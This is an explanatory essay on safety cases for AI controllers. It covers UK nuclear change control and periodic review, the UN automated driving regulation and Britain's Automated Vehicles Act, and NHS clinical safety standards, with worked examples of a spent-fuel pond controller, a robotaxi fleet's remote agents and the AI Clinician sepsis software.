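| 13 | Refer safety questions to a nuclear safety committee |
| 14 | Produce and assess safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning |
| 15 | Review and reassess the safety cases periodically |
| 22 | Grade and control changes to the plant that may affect safety |
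| 23 | Keep within the limits that the safety case identifies |
| 36 | Grade and control changes to organisation and resources that may affect safety |

Condition 11 is close to what San Francisco wanted California to require of robotaxi companies after the blackout. Under a rule like condition 36, a robotaxi company would have to review how cutting the number of its remote agents would affect safety.

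### Grading a change by the harm it could do

Condition 22 covers "any modification or experiment" that may affect safety. The licence defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, also lists changes to safety-related software. The operator grades each change, typically into one of four categories.

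| Category | What could happen if the change is badly conceived or carried out | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | A substantial increase in radiological risk, possibly beyond the site | Usually approves it beforehand |
| 2/B | A significant but less serious increase, mainly on the site | Receives information about it |
| 3/C | Minor consequences at most | Does not normally consider it |
| 4/D | No effect on nuclear safety | None |

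Engineers usually expect their own changes to work, so a grade based on the likelihood of failure would tend to be too low. ONR therefore wants the grade to reflect the consequences of a failure if no safety system or person intervenes. It allows limited credit for a proven safety system if the change clearly does not affect that system.

More serious changes get more reviewers. Assessors who are independent of the proposal examine it, and the nuclear safety committee advises on it. The committee has at least seven members, and at least one member independent of the operator's business must attend each meeting. ONR can veto members and receives a record of each meeting within 14 days. The operator may reject the committee's advice but must tell ONR why. However, condition 13 does not require members to read the analyses behind a proposal, which QinetiQ failed to do in the Nimrod review.

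For the most serious changes, ONR can set hold points in the work, where the operator must stop until ONR gives written consent. It can also halt a change already under way.

ONR also expects reviewers to look beyond the altered part and consider other safety cases that the change affects, the combined effect of several changes, and common causes of failure. The operator keeps a register of current and planned changes so that two teams don't make conflicting changes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful without a review of this kind.

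### A retrained cooling controller

Suppose a site keeps spent fuel in a pond with 2,000 tonnes of water. The fuel gives off one megawatt of heat. A controller trained to minimize electricity use sets the speed of the pumps that send the water through a cooler. If the water gets too hot, a simple thermostat with its own sensor starts a standby pump. After an unusually hot summer, the engineers retrain the controller on the latest data.

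The engineer in charge proposes a grade based on the possible consequences of a mistake. The thermostat would catch a mistake, but it is a safety system, so the engineer has to leave it out at first. Without cooling, the water warms by one degree every 2.3 hours. It would go from 30 degrees to boiling in about a week and boil away over the following weeks. The exposed fuel could then release radioactivity beyond the site, which points to 1/A rather than 3/C. Nobody has changed the pipes and the new version scores better in tests, but the scores concern only how likely a mistake is.

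The engineer might ask for credit for the thermostat, so an assessor has to check whether the retraining affects it. During the hot summer, staff ran the standby pump alongside the others, and the controller learned from that data to do the same on warm days. The standby pump may therefore already be running when the thermostat needs to start it. In that case the thermostat still works, but there is no spare pump for it to turn on. An engineer who tested only how well the new version controls the temperature would miss this. The grade should stay at 1/A unless the engineers bar the controller from using the standby pump.

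The operator's design authority, the group responsible for understanding how the plant is supposed to work, then reviews the proposal. Independent assessors check the safety argument, the committee advises, and ONR may require its consent before each stage. The new version might only display its settings in the first stage, while the old one runs the pumps, and then control one pump in the second. The operator also has to update staff instructions, training and the maintenance schedule.

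Splitting the change into smaller ones could also make the grade too low. If the engineers retrained the controller every month and each version ran the pond half a degree warmer, every step would look minor. After a year the water would be six degrees warmer and 14 hours closer to boiling. ONR tells its inspectors to check that operators have not inappropriately split up a serious change.

The operator grades its own changes, which is the weak point of this system. A change wrongly graded 3/C would normally never reach ONR and might get little independent scrutiny inside the company. Inspectors check the grades of a sample of changes, so they will probably catch an operator that habitually misgrades changes this way but could easily miss a single case.

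### What the ten-yearly review examines

Condition 15 requires a "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases" but does not mention ten years. ONR can set the interval. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the usual practice in its guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), which recommends a review of all important aspects of safety, "typically every ten years".

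Unlike a review of a change, a periodic review starts from the plant as it is now, so it can find ageing equipment, outdated standards and the accumulated effect of small changes. The IAEA's guide divides the review into 14 safety factors. The last column below applies them to the fictional pond.

| Group | Safety factors | A question about the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Design; actual condition; equipment qualification; ageing | Is the standby pump wearing out faster than expected? |
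| Safety analysis | Deterministic analysis; probabilistic assessment; hazard analysis | Could one fire disable the controller, the thermostat and the pumps? |
| Experience | The plant's safety performance; experience from other plants and research | Has the same controller caused trouble elsewhere? |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Can the staff still run the pumps by hand? |
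| Environment | Radiological impact | Are releases from the site as low as expected? |

Several factors concern interactions. Hazard analysis covers events such as fires and floods, which can affect many systems at once. Probabilistic assessment estimates how likely combinations of failures are, including failures with a common cause. Human factors and emergency planning cover the people the plant depends on.

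Reviewers who assess each factor separately could still miss a connection between them. For example, one team might find the worn pump under ageing while another finds the controller's new behaviour under procedures. The IAEA therefore also recommends a global assessment of all the findings, and describes the interfaces between the factors in an appendix. It is now revising the guide and has sent a draft to its member states for comment.

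The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that its process already meets the aims of periodic reviews, according to *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, a page from the electricity research institute EPRI. The NRC reviews plants before they start, during operation and before it extends their licences. It was judging its own system, but it has a point, because a review every ten years adds less if the reviews in between are thorough.

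Britain's periodic reviews have had problems too. In October 2026, ONR's annual report on the industry cited "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B" among its reasons for demanding stronger performance, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). ONR still judged the industry as a whole safe and secure.

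### What three regulators said about AI in 2024

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators state that it contains no requirements or guidance, and that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others do not have to accept it.

They classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. When a failure could be serious, the main question is whether people can check the output in time. The fictional pond warms slowly enough that staff could approve each new pump setting, but they might have no time to check the output of an AI system that protects a reactor.

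An AI system with no direct effect on safety can still affect it indirectly. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Unnecessary turbine shutdowns then become more frequent, and these shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems. An engineer who graded the AI system only as a maintenance-planning tool would set the grade too low.

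The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. An operator therefore has no sound failure probability for the pond's controller to use in a probabilistic assessment. Like Winther and Fredriksen, the regulators consider testing alone insufficient and would rather have simpler equipment keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. They think AI would be very hard to justify where conventional equipment could not prevent severe consequences.

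They also warn that the same AI system at several reactors could be a common cause of failure. One operator's register of changes would not reveal the shared system if the other reactors belonged to other companies.

### Trials and research since then

ONR and the Environment Agency had already held a regulatory "sandbox" on AI, in which regulators and companies discuss how they might show that a new technology is safe before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) announced the results. A second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with £261,028 of government funding, according to ONR (2025).

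According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the second group examined AI that looks for defects in radiographs of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste. Neither was a controller, and both models would stop learning before they went into service.

The participants drafted parts of mock safety cases whose main claims were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in future. They found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. But the project aimed to speed up the use of AI, and its partners included companies interested in using it, so their finding is weaker evidence than a licensing decision. ONR (2026) says that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will make any future decisions.

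The third claim is the hardest to support when a supplier can update the model. ONR warns that such updates can invalidate earlier evidence, and that the operator remains legally accountable for them. It recommends a way to work out which changes affect the inputs, the model's behaviour or downstream safety functions, so that not every change requires complete revalidation.

ONR also commissioned research on AI, with support from the safety consultancy Adelard. According to ONR's summary, researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but they think operators can use AI in many applications if they combine it with other technology.

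The NRC has recently talked more about its own use of AI. In September 2026 its officials were preparing a "reformulated" AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The benefits they described were mainly internal, such as less administrative work for inspectors.

The licence conditions and periodic reviews are in force, but AI controllers at nuclear sites are still mostly proposals. ONR's sandbox report notes that few AI systems are in operational use, particularly in support of safety functions. ONR also expects to publish new Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases, in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

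### Models that change in weeks

The three regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow way of making changes. If the pond's engineers retrained the controller every four weeks, they would produce about 130 versions in the ten years between periodic reviews. If a 1/A review took six months, reviewers working on one version at a time could approve only 20 in that period. The engineers would have to retrain less often or find reasons to lower the grade.

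Retraining less often may be the right answer, because the pond changes slowly and its operator gains little from a new model every month. Changes that nobody makes deliberately are harder to deal with. If the cooler gradually clogs, the old model has to work in conditions absent from its training data. Nobody has proposed a modification, so nothing starts a review under condition 22, and the next periodic review may be years away. ONR calls monitoring crucial for this reason, but the operator has to decide in advance which measurements will reopen the safety case.

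Slow approvals have also attracted criticism that has little to do with AI. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), from nuclear-news, reports that a government taskforce found in November 2025 that nuclear regulation involved more process than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown longer and more complex. Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint about military safety cases. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. Shorter safety cases would be easier to review again after a change, as long as they still include the assumptions.

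### Limits approved in advance

Reviewers could approve a set of limits once instead of examining every version of a model. Condition 23 provides a precedent, since the safety case identifies the limits for an operation and staff can adjust the plant within them. The three regulators also mention "pre-determined change control" for AI but don't work out the details.

At the pond, reviewers could set a minimum pump speed that removes all the heat even on the hottest day, and bar the controller from using the standby pump. A conventional device would enforce both rules. The reviewers would also approve the retraining procedure and the tests that each version must pass. With the device in place, no version could overheat the pond by choosing a bad pump speed, so the operator could treat each retraining as a minor change. Reviewers could concentrate on the device, and engineers would have less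 reason to grade a change too low.

But the limits depend on assumptions. If the site moves hotter fuel into the pond, the minimum speed may be too low even though nobody has changed the controller. A new version of the controller could also wear out the pumps by switching between two permitted speeds every minute. And if the operator no longer submits each version, ONR may not learn that several sites have installed the same faulty one.

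The pond's operator can deal with most of these problems by limiting how often the speed changes, reviewing the limits whenever the fuel changes, and notifying ONR of every new version. This works because engineers can calculate a safe range for the pumps. They cannot calculate one for AI that inspects welds, because it must be able to report either a defect or no defect, and either answer can be wrong. Somebody therefore has to test each new version on welds whose condition is known. According to ONR's sandbox report, good manufacturing leaves few defective welds for training such a model, and the same shortage makes it hard to test.

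## Automated driving rules that require a safety case

Carmakers in many countries will soon need a safety case before they can sell a driverless car, just as British nuclear operators need one to keep their licences. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. An automated driving system is an AI controller that does all the driving under stated conditions, as in a robotaxi. The rules don't cover driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the driving.

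### Which countries the rules bind

The forum voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two different treaties, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Once one of the 1958 treaty's 62 parties has approved a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition.

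The 1958 version is still legally a draft, despite headlines about its adoption. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July as Regulation No. 185. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. That is unlikely because every party that voted in June voted in favour. A country can also opt out without stopping the others.

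The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is not directly binding. Signatories should start putting some or all of it into national law, but they can decline if they explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of documents on vehicle regulation. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders.

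China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Before the vote, Inside Global Tech expected the European Union to add the Regulation to its approval system soon afterwards, and Japan and South Korea to follow (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

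### What the manufacturer must show, and to whom

According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and create no unreasonable risk. No single test can establish this. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the meeting record).

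Under the 1958 treaty, the manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority, which can appoint a testing company to do the technical work.

| Part | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Sets up policies, staff and processes for controlling risk over the system's whole life | Audits them; can refuse a certificate |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Assesses the argument; can refuse approval |
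| Tests | Tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and shows that the simulations are credible | Runs its own tests to confirm the claims; can refuse approval |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Collects data from cars in use and reports safety problems | Examines the reports; can demand corrections and ultimately withdraw approval |

The authority checks the safety case with its own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows the assessor to pick scenarios from the claims in the case, and to test the car at or beyond the limits of the conditions it was designed for. If one claim is that the car can handle traffic lights that are out, the assessor can switch off the lights at a test track and watch how the car responds. But a track test involves only one or two cars, so it doesn't show how a large number of them would behave together in an outage.

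Only the authority that grants the approval carries out this review. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers also applied to countries receiving a car approved elsewhere. The UK replied that it applied only to the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An authority in one country could therefore approve a robotaxi that operates in a city whose fire service it has never consulted. National law has to address this, for example through taxi licences.

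In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them, and asked whether to rewrite the section on assessment.

### When one model does all the driving

Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems respond flexibly and need fewer detailed maps, but warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. A safety case for these systems is harder to write because engineers have fewer intermediate steps they can check separately.

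ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, helps with part of this. It sets out how to derive safety requirements for an AI component in a road vehicle, choose and check the training data, test the result and argue that it is safe enough. But it covers AI inside the vehicle, so an engineering team could follow it in full without learning how many remote agents the fleet has.

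Model updates raise the same difficulty as the retrained controller at the nuclear pond. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that they don't have to approve each new version. But unlike the pond's controller, a model that does all the driving may have no simple device behind it to block dangerous commands, so safety would depend much more on the audit.

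### One indicator, worked through

In-service monitoring is useful only if the company knows what to look for. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in the US in 2020, calls for the developer to prepare a safety case covering the product's whole life and to have it independently assessed. It also ties monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

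Suppose the fictional fleet of 800 cars has a safety case claiming that a car waiting for help seldom blocks a lane for long. The claim rests on the assumption that agents answer almost every request within 30 seconds. The company sets its threshold at one late answer per thousand requests in a month. If each car sends five requests a day, the fleet sends 120,000 in 30 days, so up to 120 answers may be late.

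One evening a small power cut causes 200 late answers. Every car eventually drives on and nobody complains, but the company has crossed its threshold. Under UL 4600, it has to find out why and correct either the system or the claim. It could put more agents on duty, or program the cars to pull over after 30 seconds without a reply. If it decides longer waits are acceptable, it has to make that argument in the safety case, where the assessor can challenge it.

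This threshold is flawed because it rises with the size of the fleet. If the company doubles its fleet, it allows itself 240 late answers a month, and an evening with 200 of them no longer counts as a breach. That many in one evening can jam a district, though they would only be a nuisance if spread over a month. A better threshold would be ten cars waiting for more than 30 seconds at the same moment, whatever the size of the fleet.

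The indicators now under discussion at the UN mostly concern the space around a single car. The European Commission reported in October 2026 on measurements from a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a good result for something a company can measure before anyone is hurt, but the indicator may miss a car stuck in a queue for remote help, because the car may have plenty of space in front of it.

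It is also uncertain whether the 200 late answers would have to appear in a report to the authority. In July 2026 the working group revised its guidance on cars that fail to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the stopped state a car enters when it cannot continue. Under the new wording, a car has failed if it doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The group removed the wording about where the car stops and postponed the question of stopped cars that contribute to a collision. A manufacturer whose safety case describes stopping in the lane might therefore have no such failure to report, even if its cars had stopped at every junction.

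### Britain's licensed operator

The UN Regulation covers the approval of vehicles, while Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also regulates the company that runs them. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is then responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle travels with no one in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and detect and deal with any problems, so a shortage of remote agents would be the operator's responsibility.

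The Act also lets the government demand information after launch, order a company to fix a problem, fine it, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. A British regulator would therefore have more power to get information than San Francisco's supervisors had when Waymo declined to give them its ratio of agents to cars.

The transport secretary appoints incident inspectors, who investigate how to prevent harm and do not assign blame. They could investigate an evening of blocked streets as a single event, whereas a police inquiry might cover only one car and one offence.

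Passenger services can run under a separate permit. Before granting one, the authority has to consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. This lets the fire brigade raise concerns while they can still influence the decision, although it can't veto the permit.

Most of these powers need detailed regulations before they can be used. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, operator licensing was still only planned in 2026, and nobody yet knew what an operator would have to prove about its staff.

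### Failures that start outside the vehicle

A thorough safety case for the vehicle isn't enough. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* that some failures come from how vehicles, companies, regulators and roads interact. An analyst who examines only the car takes everything outside it as given. Burton and colleagues therefore start with a much wider system, including other traffic, emergency services and the responsible authorities, and look for causes in management and governance as well as in technology.

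They apply this to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. It detected that a collision was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake in such cases, because false alarms would cause needless braking and an attentive operator was supposed to take over, but the operator was looking at her phone.

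The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and the state's oversight of testing. A safety case for the car alone would assume that the operator is watching the road. Whether that is true depends on how well the company trains and supervises its operators, and on whether anyone in government checks that it does.

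This analysis was done in hindsight, after the NTSB had identified most of the causes, so it is weak evidence that the approach would find new ones. Burton and colleagues' second example is stronger because they compared British motorway rules with the rules for automated lane keeping before such systems were in public use. On some British motorways, a red X over a lane means drivers must leave it. The lane-keeping rules neither mentioned these signs nor required the car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore have met every requirement and still stayed in a closed lane, possibly heading for a broken-down vehicle or a road crew.

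The UN Regulation partly addresses this criticism by requiring the authority to audit the manufacturer's management as well as the car. In Tempe, an auditor might have asked how Uber kept its operators alert. But the audit doesn't cover the regulators, and a gap like the one over the red X lies between two sets of official rules, so a manufacturer could report it but not close it.

### Would any of them have caught the queue?

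In the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of cars needed the same few agents at once. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to examine that situation before launch. The nearest provision in the UN Regulation is probably paragraph 6.1.2.3, which concerns "unreasonable disruption to traffic". Guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 explains that a car may still slow down for traffic lights or wait at a turn, even if others have to adjust. A robotaxi that stands at a dark junction for 40 minutes seems to breach the paragraph, so an assessor could ask the manufacturer what might cause that.

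But the assessor would find the queue only by also asking how many cars share the agents. Approval for a vehicle type doesn't depend on how many of those vehicles a company later puts in one city, so the approved type stays the same if the fleet grows from 100 cars to 1,000.

The draft is also weak on remote help. It mentions "remote" functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination, which disables automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal for the UN to define the rest. The working group listed remote assistance among the topics its first version had not addressed.

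One piece of draft guidance could add to the queue of requests for remote staff. Automated cars need a way to follow instructions from police officers and others directing traffic, and the guidance lets manufacturers use remote staff for this. In a blackout, officers direct traffic at junctions where the lights are out, so their hand signals could generate requests to the same staff who are already handling requests about the traffic lights.

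The UK came closer to addressing the problem in October 2026, when it suggested that the working group might develop requirements for how a car performs "when expected remote support is not provided". The group's proposed terms of reference would give it until January 2029 to deliver new drafts. A rule that a car must clear the lane on its own if remote support doesn't respond would have helped a great deal in San Francisco. But the rule would apply to one car at a time, so someone would still have to ask whether 400 cars could all find somewhere to pull over in the same few streets.

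That question fits better in Britain's operator licence. The licensing authority could require the operator to show how many agents it needs in an emergency and to apply again before it enlarges its fleet. The Act allows this but doesn't require it, so whether it happens depends on the regulations still to come. An assessor working to UL 4600 could also raise the question, but a company that wants to avoid it can choose not to use the standard.

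### Industry's objections

Carmakers' and suppliers' associations helped write the UN rules, and the carmakers' association, OICA, welcomed the result. Their main dispute since then has been about duplicated approvals. One proposal would have the same authority certify a company's management system and approve its vehicles. OICA and two other associations objected in September 2026 that authorities would then approve the same management system two or three times. A company seeking approval for one model in Germany and another in the Netherlands, for example, would have to go through audits in both countries. It is also unclear what would happen to the other certificates if somebody successfully challenged one of them. The associations want authorities to be able to agree to use each other's certificates.

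One argument for the stricter rule is that an authority that relies on another's audit to approve a car may assume that the other looked closely, as the Ministry of Defence did with QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case. A second audit costs money but could catch something the first one missed. It would be cheaper to give the second authority the full audit report along with the certificate, and the right to question the auditors.

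The rules could lower costs for companies that sell in several countries. Li Keqiang, chief scientist at a Chinese research centre for connected vehicles, said that common rules could spare them duplicate research and testing, according to Zhang (2026), in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role*. He gave no figures. The saving will be smaller where countries add their own rules, as China is doing, and much smaller for companies that operate in only one country.

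More specifically, the associations object to using sudden deceleration as the trigger for storing detailed recordings from lorries over several months. They argue that it is too sensitive and would produce too many recordings, and suggest triggers that are more likely to indicate a crash. Their suggestion makes sense for studying collisions, but a car that stops gently and blocks a junction sets off neither kind of trigger, so regulators would need to collect the length and location of stops separately.

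Confidentiality is harder to resolve because a company may be especially reluctant to share the information a reviewer most needs, such as Waymo's staffing ratio. A similar problem could arise between companies under a British suggestion to let the supplier of a driving system obtain its own approval, which several carmakers could then use. The system would go through one independent audit instead of one for every model of car. But the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker could then depend on a driving system without having read its safety case.

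A company can show its figures to an authority without publishing them, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse a review, though a better one to limit who else sees the results. If access is limited, the city's dispatchers, who have to plan for the next blackout, may still not know how many agents are on duty.

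## Hospitals: a sepsis treatment system and two safety cases

A carmaker's safety case can describe a car in detail but leave out the city where it will drive. The National Health Service (NHS) in England addresses this problem for software by asking for two safety cases, one from the company that makes the software and one from the hospital that uses it. Software that recommends treatment for sepsis is an example of what the company and the hospital can each know.

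### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluid through a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid builds up in the body and can cause organ failure. Specialists still debate how to balance the two treatments. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

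Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. It could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 people in intensive care in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the software divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. For each state it picks one of 25 combinations of doses. During training it received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care, and a penalty if not.

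A doctor reads the AI Clinician's recommendation and decides what to give the patient, since the software is not connected to a drug pump. It still counts as an AI controller when staff follow it, because its output then changes what the patient receives. If a doctor accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations without working out a dose herself, the software has set 95 doses. The doctor is also the fallback, so safety depends on how carefully she checks the recommendations, and her level of care can change after the hospital installs the software.

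### Four hazardous decisions

The developers had some evidence that the AI Clinician was effective but had done little to assess its safety. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with safety engineers from the University of York to assess it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Specialists don't agree on the correct doses, so the team used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that are almost always wrong, then counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 recorded treatment decisions.

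| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D: Normal blood pressure, but a large build-up of fluid and high pressure in the central veins | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

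In A, B and D, the AI Clinician made the hazardous decision less often than the doctors did. In C, which was rare, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The researchers then retrained the software. They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each of the four decisions, a figure they found by trial and error. In total, the doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or 6.6 per cent fewer, and the retrained version 18,929, or 12 per cent fewer. (The counts for the four conditions add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the study's total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. If the larger total is right, the reductions are about 11 and 16 per cent.)

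These are modest improvements. The penalty discourages hazardous decisions but doesn't forbid them, and the retrained software still recommended one in 1.9 per cent of cases. A few lines of conventional code could check the four conditions, so a hospital could add a guard that holds back such a recommendation until a doctor has reviewed it. The guard should not block these recommendations completely, because they are sometimes right. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

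For the same reason, the table probably makes the doctors look more careless than they were. They were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, which may have been sensible. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but they acknowledge that some remained in the data.

The study also used the recorded results of the doctors' treatment to estimate how well each way of dosing would work overall. The original software scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the doctors about 0. The retrained version lost points for decisions that carried no penalty for the original, so a lower score was to be expected. None of the scores shows that patients would live longer, because nobody had treated a patient on the software's advice.

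### The six stages of AMLAS

Festor and colleagues followed the principles of AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, present as a way to justify the safety of a machine-learning component within a particular system. Its six stages look like this for the AI Clinician:

| Stage | What the developers do | For the AI Clinician |
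|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system around the model, its hazards and the model's part in them | The model advises intensive care doctors, who could give too much or too little of either treatment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn the hazards into requirements that somebody can test | Do not recommend leaving very low blood pressure untreated |
| 3. Data | Check that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced | Are old records from Boston a good guide to patients in another hospital today? |
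| 4. Learning | Train the model and justify the choices | Subtract 30 points for each hazardous decision |
| 5. Verification | Test the model against the requirements | Count the hazardous recommendations |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the wider system and test it there | Observe what doctors do with the recommendations |

Developers can go back to an earlier stage. For example, when verification showed that the original AI Clinician still made hazardous recommendations, the researchers returned to the learning stage and changed the reward. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the full method produces 34 items of evidence.

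The 2022 study concentrated on stages 1, 2, 4 and 5. It relied on the developers' original publication for the data and left testing in a hospital for later. The verification would have been stronger with counts from other patients' records, because the published counts come from the records the software had learned from.

Another difficulty was that Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes this limit. An engineer can show a pedestrian detector a thousand photographs and count its mistakes. Sepsis treatment has no such known answers, so the researchers could count clearly hazardous recommendations but not correct ones.

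The AI Clinician was a proof of concept that its developers did not intend for use as it stood, and the study is now four years old. A 2023 experiment used 24 patient cases to test how the software's advice changes doctors' prescriptions. This measures how much control the software has over the dose, although no real patients were at risk. Evidence from real treatment is still scarce across the field. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most research on AI and fluid treatment still uses past patient records. It describes software that advises doctors as appropriate at this stage, but calls for stronger evidence before any system acts unsupervised.

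### Two standards for one piece of software

Stage 6 of AMLAS takes place in a hospital, and the developers may know little about how that hospital works. In England, one standard (DCB0129) applies to manufacturers of health software and another (DCB0160) to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use it. Both date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018.

The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep a hazard log, which lists what could harm a patient and what prevents it, and write a clinical safety case. Each also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who is responsible for this work. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, the manufacturer's documents must be good enough for the hospital to assess its own risks.

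If a hospital installs a successor to the AI Clinician, the manufacturer can list reasonable safeguards in its hazard log, but only the hospital can find out whether those safeguards work on its wards.

| What the manufacturer writes | What the hospital has to find out |
|---|---|
| A doctor checks every recommendation. | How many patients does one doctor cover at night? |
| The software uses the latest blood pressure reading. | How late do nurses enter readings on a busy shift? |
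| The software takes account of all the fluid the patient has received. | Does fluid given in the ambulance reach the hospital's records? |
| If the software is unavailable, doctors choose the dose. | Would the same outage take away the patients' charts? |
| The software is unsuitable for patients who need unusually high blood pressure. | Who switches it off when such a patient arrives? |

The first safeguard can fail simply because a doctor has too many recommendations to check. If a unit has 20 patients and the software issues a recommendation for each patient every four hours, a doctor who spends five minutes on each check needs 100 minutes out of every 240. If one doctor covers two such units at night, the checks take 200 minutes, leaving 40 for everything else. If all the recommendations appear at midnight, the doctor won't finish checking the last one until after 3 a.m. She would probably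 start accepting them unread. The manufacturer's safety case would still be correct about the software, just as every remote agent for a robotaxi fleet can work properly while the queue grows.

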